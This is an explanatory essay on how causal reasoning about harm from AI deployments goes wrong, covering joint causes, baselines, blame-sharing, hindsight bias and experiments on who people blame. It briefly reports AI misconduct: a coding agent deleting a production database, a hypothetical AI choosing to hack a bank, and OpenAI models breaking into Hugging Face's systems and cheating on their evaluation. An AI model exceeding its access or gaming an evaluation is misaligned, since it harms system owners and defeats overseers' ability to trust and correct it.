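# Errors in tracing how AI deployments cause harm

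## What it means to say that an AI deployment caused harm

An AI deployment is the release of an AI system into ordinary use, such as when a hospital starts using software that ranks its patients, or a company gives a coding agent (a program in which a language model decides which commands to run) access to its servers. When somebody then gets hurt or loses something, people ask whether the deployment caused it. Developers and regulators ask a similar question in advance about harm they hope to prevent. The answer to either question is a claim about cause and effect. Such claims go wrong in fairly regular ways, which statisticians, psychologists and philosophers were studying long before AI systems were deployed.

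The claim that an AI deployment caused harm can often mean several things, some true and some false of the same event. This is because, before any harm occurs, a person or another program usually acts on the system's output, or fails to, in a workplace with its own safeguards and faults.

### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, and harm is the bad outcome once it has come about. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, draw this line for AI and put a model's capabilities on the hazard side: a high score on a test of hacking skill is at most a proxy for hazard, and no measure of damage. A *route to harm* is the sequence of events and conditions that leads from the hazard to the harm. (Risk modelling is the practice of writing such routes down and estimating their likelihood and severity.)

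In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live (production) database of a firm called SaaStr. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) identifies the hazard as a set of software tests that shared the live database, the agent's action as running those tests, and the harm as the loss of the data. The shared database was hazardous, but no data was lost until the agent ran the tests.

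A *but-for cause* is something without which the harm would not have happened. In Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg gives the legal example of a plaintiff who would have crossed the road unhurt but for the defendant's speeding through a red light.

Harms tend to have more than one but-for cause. *Joint causes* are all needed for the harm, so removing any one of them prevents it, as a gas explosion needs both the leak and the spark. An *alternative cause* could bring about the same harm by itself. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. Under the plain but-for test, the drone did not cause the deaths, since the refugees would have died anyway,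 but hardly anyone will accept that. The paper revises the test by holding fixed some of what actually happened, in this case that the rebels never attacked, and then asking the but-for question again. The refugees would then have survived without the bombing, so it counts as a cause.

Whether causes are joint or alternative also changes what an investigator should infer from finding one of them. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) explains that if either of two causes could have produced an effect, finding one makes the other less likely. If the effect needs both, finding one can make the other more likely. So an investigator who stops looking after finding a faulty model has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the other possible causes were alternatives to it.

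The last term is the *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the AI system. Ambuehl and colleagues give an everyday example of forgetting it, in which a firm that advertises heavily every December credits the campaign with holiday sales it might have made anyway.

### A hospital example

In this invented example, an AI system ranks the patients on a ward so that nurses know whom to review first. It misses 10% of the patients who are deteriorating. Nurses fail to overrule a miss 50% of the time, and 40% of the time there is no second check. A patient is harmed only if all three failures occur.

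The hazard here is the wrong ranking, and the route to harm runs from it through the nurse's failure and the absent check to the injury. The three failures are joint causes, so each of them is a but-for cause of every harm that comes about this way. A wrong drug dose that would have injured the same patient whatever the ranking would be an alternative cause. As for the baseline, the figures leave it open. They do not tell anyone whether nurses working without the software would have missed more patients or fewer. (How the three percentages combine is a separate matter, with traps of its own.)

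### Observing a cause and setting it

Much of the reasoning about harm depends on a distinction that ordinary language blurs. P(harm | X) is the probability of harm in the cases where X is observed. P(harm | do(X)) is the probability of harm when someone intervenes to set X. The notation belongs to a framework for diagramming causes and calculating their effects, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the 1980s on. Ambuehl and colleagues describe the do-operation as surgery on a diagram of causes, in which one disconnects X from its usual causes, fixes its value, and sees what follows.

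The effect of X is then the difference P(harm | do(X)) − P(harm | do(not X)). Wang and colleagues write the claim in an incident report in this form, with the hazard as X. In the hospital example, P(harm | do(second check)) is zero, because guaranteeing a second check for every patient removes one of the conditions necessary for the harm.

*Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) describes a study of pneumonia patients from the mid-1990s that shows how much observing and setting can differ. The researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, and a program that learned readable rules found, oddly, that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia very high-risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. P(death |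 asthma) was therefore low. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know P(death | asthma, do(send home)), and the low figure does not show that this risk is low, because it resulted from care that patients sent home would not receive.

Caruana thinks a neural network trained for the same task had probably picked up the same pattern, and that using it to decide admissions could have hurt asthmatics. The researchers used a simpler statistical model on patients instead. The rule was sound as a prediction, but a deployment that changes who gets care is an action, and treating the rule as advice on how to act would have been a mistake.

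### Looking forward and looking back

Before launch, a safety team asks what a system could lead to, whereas an investigator asks what led to a harm that has already happened. The survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) calls these the forward and backward settings, and places forward analysis mostly at the design stage of a system. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) argues that Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability) cannot turn an answer to the first question into an answer to the second. John Stuart Mill remarked in 1843 that the effects of causes are generally easier to study than the causes of effects, but according to the 2013 paper, later writers mostly ignored him.

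*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% under either treatment, but the treatments differ in whether they are to blame when a patient dies. Treatment 1 is never to blame, because a patient who died after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 is to blame about half the time, because half of the patients it killed would have recovered untreated.

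Survival rates do not show this difference, however large the trial. Finding it requires knowing how the treatments work. Richens and colleagues use the standard name for the missing quantity, the *probability of necessity*. This expresses the but-for test as a number, the probability that the harm would not have happened without X, given that X and the harm both happened.

Investigators can still make progress on the backward question. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) notes that people often answer a "why" question by asking several forward questions and combining the effects into an explanation. An investigator at the hospital can ask what difference a second check would have made for this patient, and then what difference a more sceptical nurse would have made.

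Ambuehl and colleagues report from the experimental literature that people tend to consider alternative causes when they reason from an effect back to its cause, but tend to neglect them when they predict an effect from a cause. This neglect is mainly a problem for the safety team, whose job is to think of the other ways in which the harm could come about. The investigator already knows the outcome, but has to explain a harm with many true causes to people who want to hear only one.

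### Harm compared with what

Two groups of researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to reason about it, and both define it by comparison. Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*. In the simple case where only the outcome matters to the person, the harm of an action a that led to outcome y is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

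Here y\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, P(y\* | a, y) is its probability given what actually happened, U measures how good an outcome is for the person, and the sum runs over all possible y\*. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default action, and a matching formula measures the benefits.

Both of the treatments described earlier raise survival from 50% to 80%. If "no treatment" is the default, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, but this net figure doesn't show that treatment 2 kills one in ten patients, all of whom would have lived without it. Two AI systems with identical overall death rates could differ in the same way.

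Whereas Richens and colleagues use a default action, Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could expect. On their definition, an event harms someone if it causes a worse outcome in place of a better one and the worse outcome falls below the default. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a European country where they don't, even if the two cases differ only in the default.

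Beckers and colleagues imagine software that is more accurate overall than doctors at reading brain scans but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. His family compares this with a doctor reading the scan, which would probably have saved him. The hospital replies that using the software is the best available policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are a fair comparison. The two sides may agree on every fact about the scan and still disagree about whether the software harmed him, because they compare his death with different alternatives.

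A judgment about harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another of their cases, a self-driving car detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. Its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If the only other option was to carry on and crash, the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob argues that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both the stationary car and the fence. If he is right about his driving, the manufacturer can't excuse his injury on the grounds that the only alternative was worse.

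Beckers and colleagues and *Counterfactual harm* each give counterexamples to the other's definition of harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes what the guidelines recommend and the patient has a rare, terrible allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues object that if following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor's action is compared with itself and the harm is zero, which seems absurd. The appendices to *Counterfactual harm* discuss nearly the same case and reply that anyone asking whether the drug did harm has "no treatment" in mind as the default. They also describe an officer who stays on the bank while a soldier is drowning. An enemy sniper shoots the soldier dead, but if the officer had swum out, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets one hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not shoot, and so implies that the officer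 harmed a man he could not have saved.

Both definitions have flaws. For AI deployments, though, the disagreement between them probably matters less than the two groups' agreement that no formula picks the default against which harm is measured. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever asks the question, and Beckers and colleagues decline to give a recipe for it. A statement that an AI system harmed someone, or that it didn't, is therefore incomplete until the speaker specifies the default.

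### Error and emphasis

Every event has too many causes to list, and many of them are little use as explanations. The Big Bang, to use Gerstenberg's example, is a cause of everything but for practical purposes explains almost nothing. People therefore routinely call one of several causes "the" cause. This practice, known as *causal selection*, is legitimate, and two people can correctly select different causes of the same patient's injury. An engineer at the hospital may say that the ranking caused the injury, because the ranking is the part she can fix. A court may say that the missing second check caused it, if the hospital owed its patients one.

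If the engineer tells the hospital's board that a second check would have made no difference, she is wrong about what would have happened, and a board that believes her will leave the gap open. The court would make the same mistake if it found that the ranking played no part. A causal judgment is an error if it implies something false about what would happen, or would have happened, if some factor were different, but not if it only emphasizes one true cause over the others.

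The test also applies to claims about more than one cause. A risk assessment that leaves out a route to harm implies that blocking the listed routes would be enough to prevent the harm. Applying the test to baselines takes some care, since a family and a hospital may each have good reason to prefer a different baseline. But answering a question about one baseline with a figure for another is an error whichever baseline is preferred.

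It can be hard to tell from a sentence or table alone which of the two is meant. Wang and colleagues label each incident in their collection with a root cause, and when a report names several, they record the one closest to the AI agent's decision. That is fine as a filing rule, but a reader who took the labels as proof that the companies' own set-ups contributed nothing would be making the engineer's mistake.

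### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about errors in causal reasoning comes from experiments, mainly on lay people. Typically, participants read about a small system of causes and judge how likely one part is given another. Some experiments use invented chemicals or aliens so that prior knowledge can't help. According to Ambuehl and colleagues' summary, participants' answers usually move in the right direction but not far enough. Higher stakes shrink such biases slightly at best, and studies that run over days or weeks often find the same broad patterns as single sessions. An AI researcher judging a system she built knows far more than these participants do, but she may also have more reason to prefer one answer. A result on lay people is a good reason to look for the same error in her, but it can't be used to estimate how often she makes it.

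Studies of AI researchers and officials don't require that leap, but there are fewer such studies. What people say in a survey or write in a policy paper may also differ from how they reason when they have to make a decision.

Records of real incidents show what happened outside the laboratory, but some contain errors. Wang and colleagues gathered 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents, first published between January 2025 and October 2026, and had language-model agents check each against the most detailed source they could open. Of these, 168 matched their sources, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name, 7 remained unconfirmed, and 2 conflicted with their sources. One of those two was a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show; the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Such collections also contain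 only the harm that somebody noticed and reported, so entry counts are a poor measure of how common each route to harm is.

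## Naming one cause when several were needed

Anyone who has to explain a harm to a board, a court or a newspaper will probably name one cause. This does no damage as long as nobody forgets the others. *Single-cause thinking* begins when people treat the named cause as the whole explanation and ignore the others because they no longer seem to have made a difference.

### How one cause comes to stand out

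Suppose a patient on the ward in the hospital example deteriorates unnoticed and dies. His death depended on the software's miss, the nurse's failure to overrule it and the lack of a second check. It also depended on the hospital having bought the software, the patient having been on that ward, and countless other conditions. Causal selection means picking one of these conditions as the cause.

People start by ruling out conditions that were normal. The hospital had owned the software for months, and most patients came to no harm, so the purchase doesn't seem to explain why this patient died on this night. An abnormal condition, such as a nurse working her first shift on the ward, seems to explain it much better.

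A condition also stands out if it breaks a norm. In *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment*, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) told students about a receptionist who ran out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor had each taken one. The rules allowed assistants, but not professors, to take pens, although both regularly did. The students tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had, even though the pens ran out only because both had taken one.

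*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which people rated intended and foreseeable actions as more causal than unintended ones, and events near the end of a chain as more causal than events near its start. In one of these experiments, the effect of timing almost vanished when only the person who acted earlier had broken a norm.

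When one cause of an outcome stands out, people give the others less weight. Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues (2015) found in *Causal Superseding* that people rate a person's action as less of a cause when somebody else involved broke a norm, even if the person's own action is the same. This happened when the outcome needed both actions, which is when overlooking one does the most damage. A reader who hears only about the norm-breaker can't tell that the other person could also have prevented the outcome.

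### Why shares of blame mislead

People who want to avoid naming a single cause often divide the blame instead. A consultant might tell the hospital's board that the software was 50% responsible for the harm to patients, the nurses 30% and the missing second check 20%. The board would naturally take this to mean that a second check for every patient would prevent a fifth of the harm.

It would prevent all of the harm, because the harm needs all three failures. Software that never missed a patient would also prevent all of it, and so would nurses who overruled every miss. Each failure therefore accounts for 100% of the harm, and the three figures sum to 300%. The total can exceed 100% because each figure separately measures how much harm would be prevented if that one failure were removed.

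The benefits of the three repairs can't be added together either. Once every patient gets a second check, better software prevents no further harm of this kind. Partial repairs also overlap. If the hospital reduces how often the second check is missing from 40% to 20%, it halves the harm, provided the other two failures stay as common. Cutting the software's misses from 10% to 5% would also halve it. Doing both prevents 75% of the harm, but a board that added the two halves would expect to prevent all of it.

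Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for tracing responsibility among AI agents and robots, use a measure that avoids the problem. A party's grade is

ρ = 1 / (|X\*| + |W\*|)

Here X\* is a smallest set of causes whose removal would have prevented the harm, W\* is the set of other factors that must be held fixed at their actual values for the removal to work, and the bars count the members of each set. If a party belongs to several such sets of causes, it gets the highest of the grades. In the hospital example, removing any one failure is enough and nothing else needs to be held fixed, so each failure gets a grade of 1. Suppose instead that two commands were each enough to send a robot into a worker. Removing only one would not have prevented the harm, so X\* must contain both, and each gets a grade of 1/2. The grades need not sum to 1, and a grade below 1 means that fixing that cause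 alone would not have been enough.

Shares of responsibility that sum to 100% are appropriate for dividing compensation. If a court orders compensation for the patient's family, the family is paid once, so the hospital's and the software company's shares have to add up to the total. It is a mistake to use those same percentages to decide what to repair.

### Whom people blame when an AI system hacks a bank

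AI systems complicate causal selection because people may not treat them quite like people or quite like tools. Carro and Lagnado studied this in five online experiments with English-speaking adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. Every participant read a story in which investigators confirmed that somebody hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange between a man and a widely used AI system. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party, which is roughly the but-for question.

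In the first study, 50 participants judged a case in which Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causality and 78 for blame, and Brown 42 and 45. They also thought the losses would have been much less likely without the AI (16) than without Brown (38).

This doesn't show why the AI's causality rating was higher than Brown's. The AI acted last, broke the law while Brown's request was innocent, and chose the method. The second study began to separate these possible reasons by changing how much the AI decided for itself. The third swapped the roles, so the AI made the request and Brown did the hacking. The average causality ratings were as follows.

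| Version of the story | Who did the hacking | Rating | Who came earlier in the chain | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack and the AI obeys | AI | 62 | Brown | 82 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | AI | 80 | Brown | 51 |
| Brown mentions his plans, and the AI chooses both the goal and the hack | AI | 78 | Brown | 48 |
| The AI orders the hack and Brown obeys | Brown | 84 | AI | 56 |
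| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses to hack | Brown | 93 | AI | 27 |

The paper gives samples of 54, 56 and 52 for the three versions in the second study, and 78 and 82 for the two role-swapped versions. (Its test statistics imply slightly different numbers, such as 82 and 86 for the role swap. That is untidy, but unlikely to matter for gaps this large.)

Closeness to the outcome can't explain the top row, where participants rated Brown as the bigger cause even though he only gave the order and the AI carried out the theft. They also rated Brown higher when the AI gave the order and he obeyed. So when both parties knowingly took part in the crime, participants rated the human higher in either role. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see an obedient AI as having little choice, but see a human as able to refuse. In an earlier experiment with humans in both roles, participants instead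 gave the higher rating to the person who carried out the order, which fits this explanation. The studies didn't measure how much control participants thought each party had, so the explanation remains a guess.

When one party made an innocent request and the other chose to hack, participants rated the hacker higher whether it was Brown or the AI. The hacker was both closer to the harm and the one who chose a criminal method, so either could explain the higher rating. Autonomy also seems to matter only up to a point, since participants rated an AI that invented its own goal about the same as one that only chose how to reach Brown's goal.

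The role swap also lets us compare a human and an AI doing the same job, and participants gave the human the higher causality rating in all four jobs. A man who ordered the hack got 82 and an AI that ordered it got 56. A man who chose to hack got 93 and an AI that chose to got 80. But participants' answers to the but-for question did not differ significantly between the human and the AI in any job, so they don't seem to have rated humans higher because they believed the human made more difference. By the test in the first section, the higher ratings reflect emphasis rather than error, although anyone who used them to decide whom to stop would be misreading them.

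### Adding a developer to the story

The fourth study, with 159 participants, added the AI's developer to the scenario. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could help to attack banks, and released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to test it properly, and Brown had left it running unsupervised to go shopping.

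The developer was far from the theft, but participants gave it almost as high a causality rating as anyone. When Brown ordered the hack, the developer was rated 78 and Brown 86. When the AI chose to hack, the developer was rated 82 and the AI 73. Neither difference was statistically significant. Closeness to the theft evidently had little effect on the ratings here. The developer had broken a norm, and participants may have assumed that a developer should know what its system can do.

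Adding the developer also appeared to reduce how much causality and blame people assigned to Brown when the AI chose to hack. His causality rating was 38, compared with 51 in the second study, and his blame rating was 36, compared with 50. The AI's ratings didn't fall significantly. When Brown had ordered the hack himself, adding the developer didn't significantly change either of his ratings. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human to the chain changes only how people judge the other humans.

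The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. Brown's causality and blame ratings did not fall by significantly more than the AI's. The stories also differed in another way, because Brown said in the second study that he wanted the money for a political campaign, and the fourth study left the campaign out. The first study had neither the campaign nor a developer, and Brown's ratings there were 42 for causality and 45 for blame. If those are the right figures to compare with, the developer probably had little effect on how people judged Brown.

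The last study, with 160 participants, produced a larger drop. It described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Where the AI chose to hack, Brown's causality rating fell to 25, although he had made the same request as before. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they didn't have to lower Brown's rating to raise a component's. They still seem to have divided causality as if there were a fixed amount of it, much as the hospital's board might. A company could exploit this habit by describing its system as more parts, without saying anything false.

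This study also contains the clearest sign that closeness to the harm matters. Participants rated the AI tool that carried out the theft higher than the AI model that planned it, 78 to 69. When Brown had ordered the hack, the difference between the two ratings was not significant.

All five studies used the same crime and gave lay participants the facts. They are probably a fair guide to how jurors, voters and newspaper readers will pick a cause once the facts of an AI incident are public. They are a weaker guide to how engineers and regulators will do so, because those groups have to find the causes first. A single bank is also too narrow a basis for general claims about AI. In other experiments covered by Carro and Lagnado's review, people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, blamed a farm robot less than a human who made the same decision, and judged machines and humans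 about equally in healthcare.

### Do people simply prefer simple explanations?

According to a popular account, people name a single cause because they like simple explanations, and one cause is simpler than three. Tania Lombrozo's *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007) provides the best-known evidence. Participants learned about diseases among imaginary aliens and had to explain why one alien had two symptoms. They could choose one disease that caused both symptoms or two diseases that caused one each.

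All else being equal, participants preferred the single disease. When Lombrozo made the pair of diseases more probable, many still chose the single one and needed disproportionately strong evidence to change their minds. Some who chose an unlikely single disease later overestimated how common it was. An incident analyst who blames a rare software fault might likewise overestimate how common such faults are. But participants gave up their preference for a single disease when the probabilities clearly favoured two.

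Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues (2017) found nearly the reverse in *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*. They had participants rate the quality of real explanations from the internet, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers to complicated questions. Simplicity did not predict higher ratings. Participants preferred explanations that invoked more causes, and Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

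Both findings can be true because the tasks differ. In Lombrozo's experiments, one disease was enough to explain everything, so a second was unnecessary unless the probabilities favored it. The Reddit explanations dealt with events for which one cause often wasn't enough. A harm with joint causes is more like the Reddit events, since the software's miss doesn't explain the patient's death without the nurse's role and the missing check.

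A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't explain well why people name only one of several necessary causes. It would better explain why an investigator chooses one big fault over two small ones when either account fits the evidence. The participants in both studies were lay people, and none were responsible for preventing the next accident. Still, the internet study gives a safety team some reason to doubt the common assumption that readers won't accept a report that names three causes.

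### How often accidents need several failures

Naming one cause would seldom do much harm if most accidents had only one. Du and Chen collected 42 public records of robot accidents, largely from US workplace-safety agencies, to make their system's test cases resemble real events. They attributed 11 to a single faulty command. Another 11 involved a missing safeguard, for example because nobody had locked off the machine or the supervisor was absent. The rest included 7 unexpected start-ups during maintenance and 6 mixtures of different failures.

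In every record with more than one failure, the harm required all of them. Du and Chen found no accident in which each of two failures would have caused the harm on its own, so they had to take cases of that kind from legal and philosophical writing.

This is suggestive, but the collection is small and some of its entries summarize many accidents at once. Du and Chen sorted the records themselves and don't say how many had more than one failure. Most industrial robots of past decades were also not AI systems. The records may be biased too, because an inspector who has found one fault that was enough to injure someone has little reason to look for a second, so alternative causes could be more common than they appear in these records.

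Du and Chen's evidence on AI agents comes only from simulations and test records. In one set-up, a team of language-model agents solved school maths problems, and one agent had a duty to combine the others' answers correctly. By their count, 138 of 145 failures had joint causes, usually a wrong answer from one agent and a breach of duty by the combining agent. The share is high partly because of the design, since they planted faults and gave one agent a duty that would have stopped most of them if fulfilled. But real deployments often assign such a duty too. When a company makes somebody responsible for checking an AI system's work, a failure to check properly is a second but-for cause of every error the check should have caught.

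Language models that investigate such failures can be worse than people at leaving the question of blame open. Du and Chen used models to judge 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused. The models named a culprit in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. A company that asks a model which agent was to blame should expect it to name one even when none was.

### The death in Tempe

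On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash the following year in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The causes of the crash combined much as they did in the hospital example. The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over, but she was looking at her phone. There was no second check, because Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving, and some months earlier it had reduced the crew of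 each car from two people to one.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also listed contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three to the company's poor safety culture. It added that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department had not sufficiently overseen automated vehicle testing.

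Prosecutors focused on a much narrower set of the same facts. In March 2019 a county attorney announced that she saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was the person closest to the death and had broken an obvious rule, so she had most of the features that make a cause stand out.

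The prosecutors may have been right about Vasquez. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed an offence, and an attentive operator would very likely have prevented the crash. But her conviction is a poor guide to preventing other crashes. If Uber had replaced her and changed nothing else, each car would still have had one person watching for hours for a rare failure, with no automatic emergency braking as a backup.

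The NTSB seems to have understood that the operator was not the only cause. Although its statement of probable cause begins with the operator, it addressed its six safety recommendations to Uber, the State of Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of vehicle administrators. Someone who read only the probable cause would learn whom to blame but little about what the NTSB wanted changed.

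### Hindsight and the point at which people stop looking

Knowing the outcome makes one cause look more obvious than it was. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. Students read about little-known events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Students who knew which outcome had happened rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

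Experts are also prone to a closely related effect. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in real cases that had gone badly. Some saw a case with its true outcome, and others saw the same case with the severity of the injury changed. When a temporary injury was described as permanent, the proportion of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. AI researchers reviewing a colleague's decision after an accident are in a similar position, although nobody seems to have run this experiment on them.

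In hindsight, people tend to blame a single cause because the ignored warning now seems clearly connected to the harm. At the hospital, an investigator may find that the nurse had noted the patient's pale skin an hour before he died, and conclude that she should have acted. To judge that fairly, the investigator would need to know how many other patients looked pale that week and recovered, since before the death the note was only one sign among many.

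Investigators also have to stop somewhere, since every cause has causes of its own. Jens Rasmussen (1990), in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents*, observed that people tracing an accident backwards tend to stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach something abnormal and familiar enough to serve as an explanation, or when they reach something they know how to cure. Machine-learning engineers will therefore often stop at the model, which they can retrain, and managers may stop at the nurse, whom they can discipline. Stopping there doesn't show that the cause before it mattered less, and a controlled test of the blamed cause can show only that this cause mattered.

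Limits on an investigation's scope can also keep it from finding every cause. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that OpenAI named two conditions: it had disabled the safeguards it normally uses in its products, and nothing automatically reviewed and blocked risky activity. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents were trying to cheat on their evaluation, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. An OpenAI team had noticed worrying activity in late May, and the company admits in hindsight that it could have responded earlier. But The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs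 were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI confined METR's investigation to the week of the attack, while OpenAI's own, less detailed report covered the full two months. METR was therefore in a good position to explain what the agents did in July, but not why the signs in May hadn't led anyone to stop them.

### One code for each risk

Safety teams can also build single-cause thinking into their paperwork before anything has gone wrong. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database maintained by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, lists 1,725 risks extracted from 74 published frameworks. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each risk gets exactly one answer on each of these points, with "other" as a third option.

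Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. In the hospital example, coding the cause as "AI" leaves out the nurse and the missing check, while coding it as "Human" leaves out the software. "Other" covers risks that arise from humans and AI together, but it also covers risks whose cause was never clearly stated, so a well-understood case with three joint causes gets the same code as a vague one.

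The timing question has a similar problem. The injury happens after deployment, but the hospital may have decided months before deployment to skip a second check for some patients. A coder who enters "post-deployment" records when the harm occurred but not when it would have been easiest to prevent.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from humans and AI systems interacting, and that their repository doesn't capture interactions between risks. They suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused risks with technical standards. But their codes describe how earlier frameworks presented each risk. This helps someone find every framework that discusses deliberate misuse, for example, but it can mislead someone choosing a remedy. A regulator who had filed the hospital case under "AI" would look to better software, when training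 the nurses might have done as much good for less money.

The repository's other classification, which sorts risks by type of harm, allows one risk to belong to several domains. The causal taxonomy could likewise list several actors and points in time for one risk, and record whether the harm requires all of them or any one is enough. The percentages would then correctly add up to more than 100%, because some risks would be counted in more than one category.

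### When naming one cause is the right thing to do

The best argument for naming only one cause is that, when several were needed, removing any one of them prevents the harm. A hospital with a limited budget need only remove whichever of the three it can remove most cheaply and reliably. If a colleague can make the second check in two minutes, while better software would take two years, the manager who says "the problem is the missing check" is giving sound advice. An unordered list of every contributing factor might only delay her.

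Repairing one cause is enough only if the repair always works. Staff skip checks when the ward is busy, and the patient then depends on the ranking and the nurse again. Where the harm is severe, it therefore makes sense to repair a second cause as well. The named cause also has to be something that somebody can change. "Human error" usually fails this requirement, because the hospital can't make its nurses infallible, but it can change how many patients each of them looks after.

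Accountability is the other good reason to name one cause. Du and Chen point out that after an accident involving many machines, the manufacturer, the software supplier, the operator and the insurer all have reason to blame one another. If they all share responsibility, perhaps none of them will pay or change anything. Naming the party that failed in its duty puts pressure on that party and gives others in the same position a reason to take more care.

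However, the causal facts alone don't determine who that party is. Du and Chen kept the facts of their simulated incidents fixed and changed only the standard that defined each party's duties. The causal grades stayed the same, but the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of the incidents. Two investigators could agree on everything that happened in Tempe but reach different verdicts on whether Uber or its operator was culpable, because they disagree about what a company owes the public when it tests a car on the road.

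A person who names one cause can avoid most of the confusion by saying whether they chose it because it is the cheapest to fix or because somebody failed in a duty. A board that hears only "the missing check caused the death" has to guess which reason the speaker had, and may conclude that the software was fine.

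## Leaving out routes to harm when looking ahead

A safety team that assesses an AI system before launch can consider only the routes to harm that its members think of, whereas an investigator can work back from log files, witnesses or a patient's notes after an accident. The team can't tell from its list whether a route is missing. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that people allow too little for such gaps, even in subjects they know well.

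### The car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a fault tree for a car that wouldn't start. A fault tree is a diagram that works back from a failure to its possible causes. The full tree had seven main branches: a weak battery, faults in the starting system, the ignition system and the fuel system, other engine trouble, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

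Students who saw the whole tree put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems". Other students saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so cases with those causes now belonged under "all other problems". Judging by the first group's estimates, the second group should have put about 47 cases there. They put 14 there and spread the other 33 over the battery, the fuel system and the engine.

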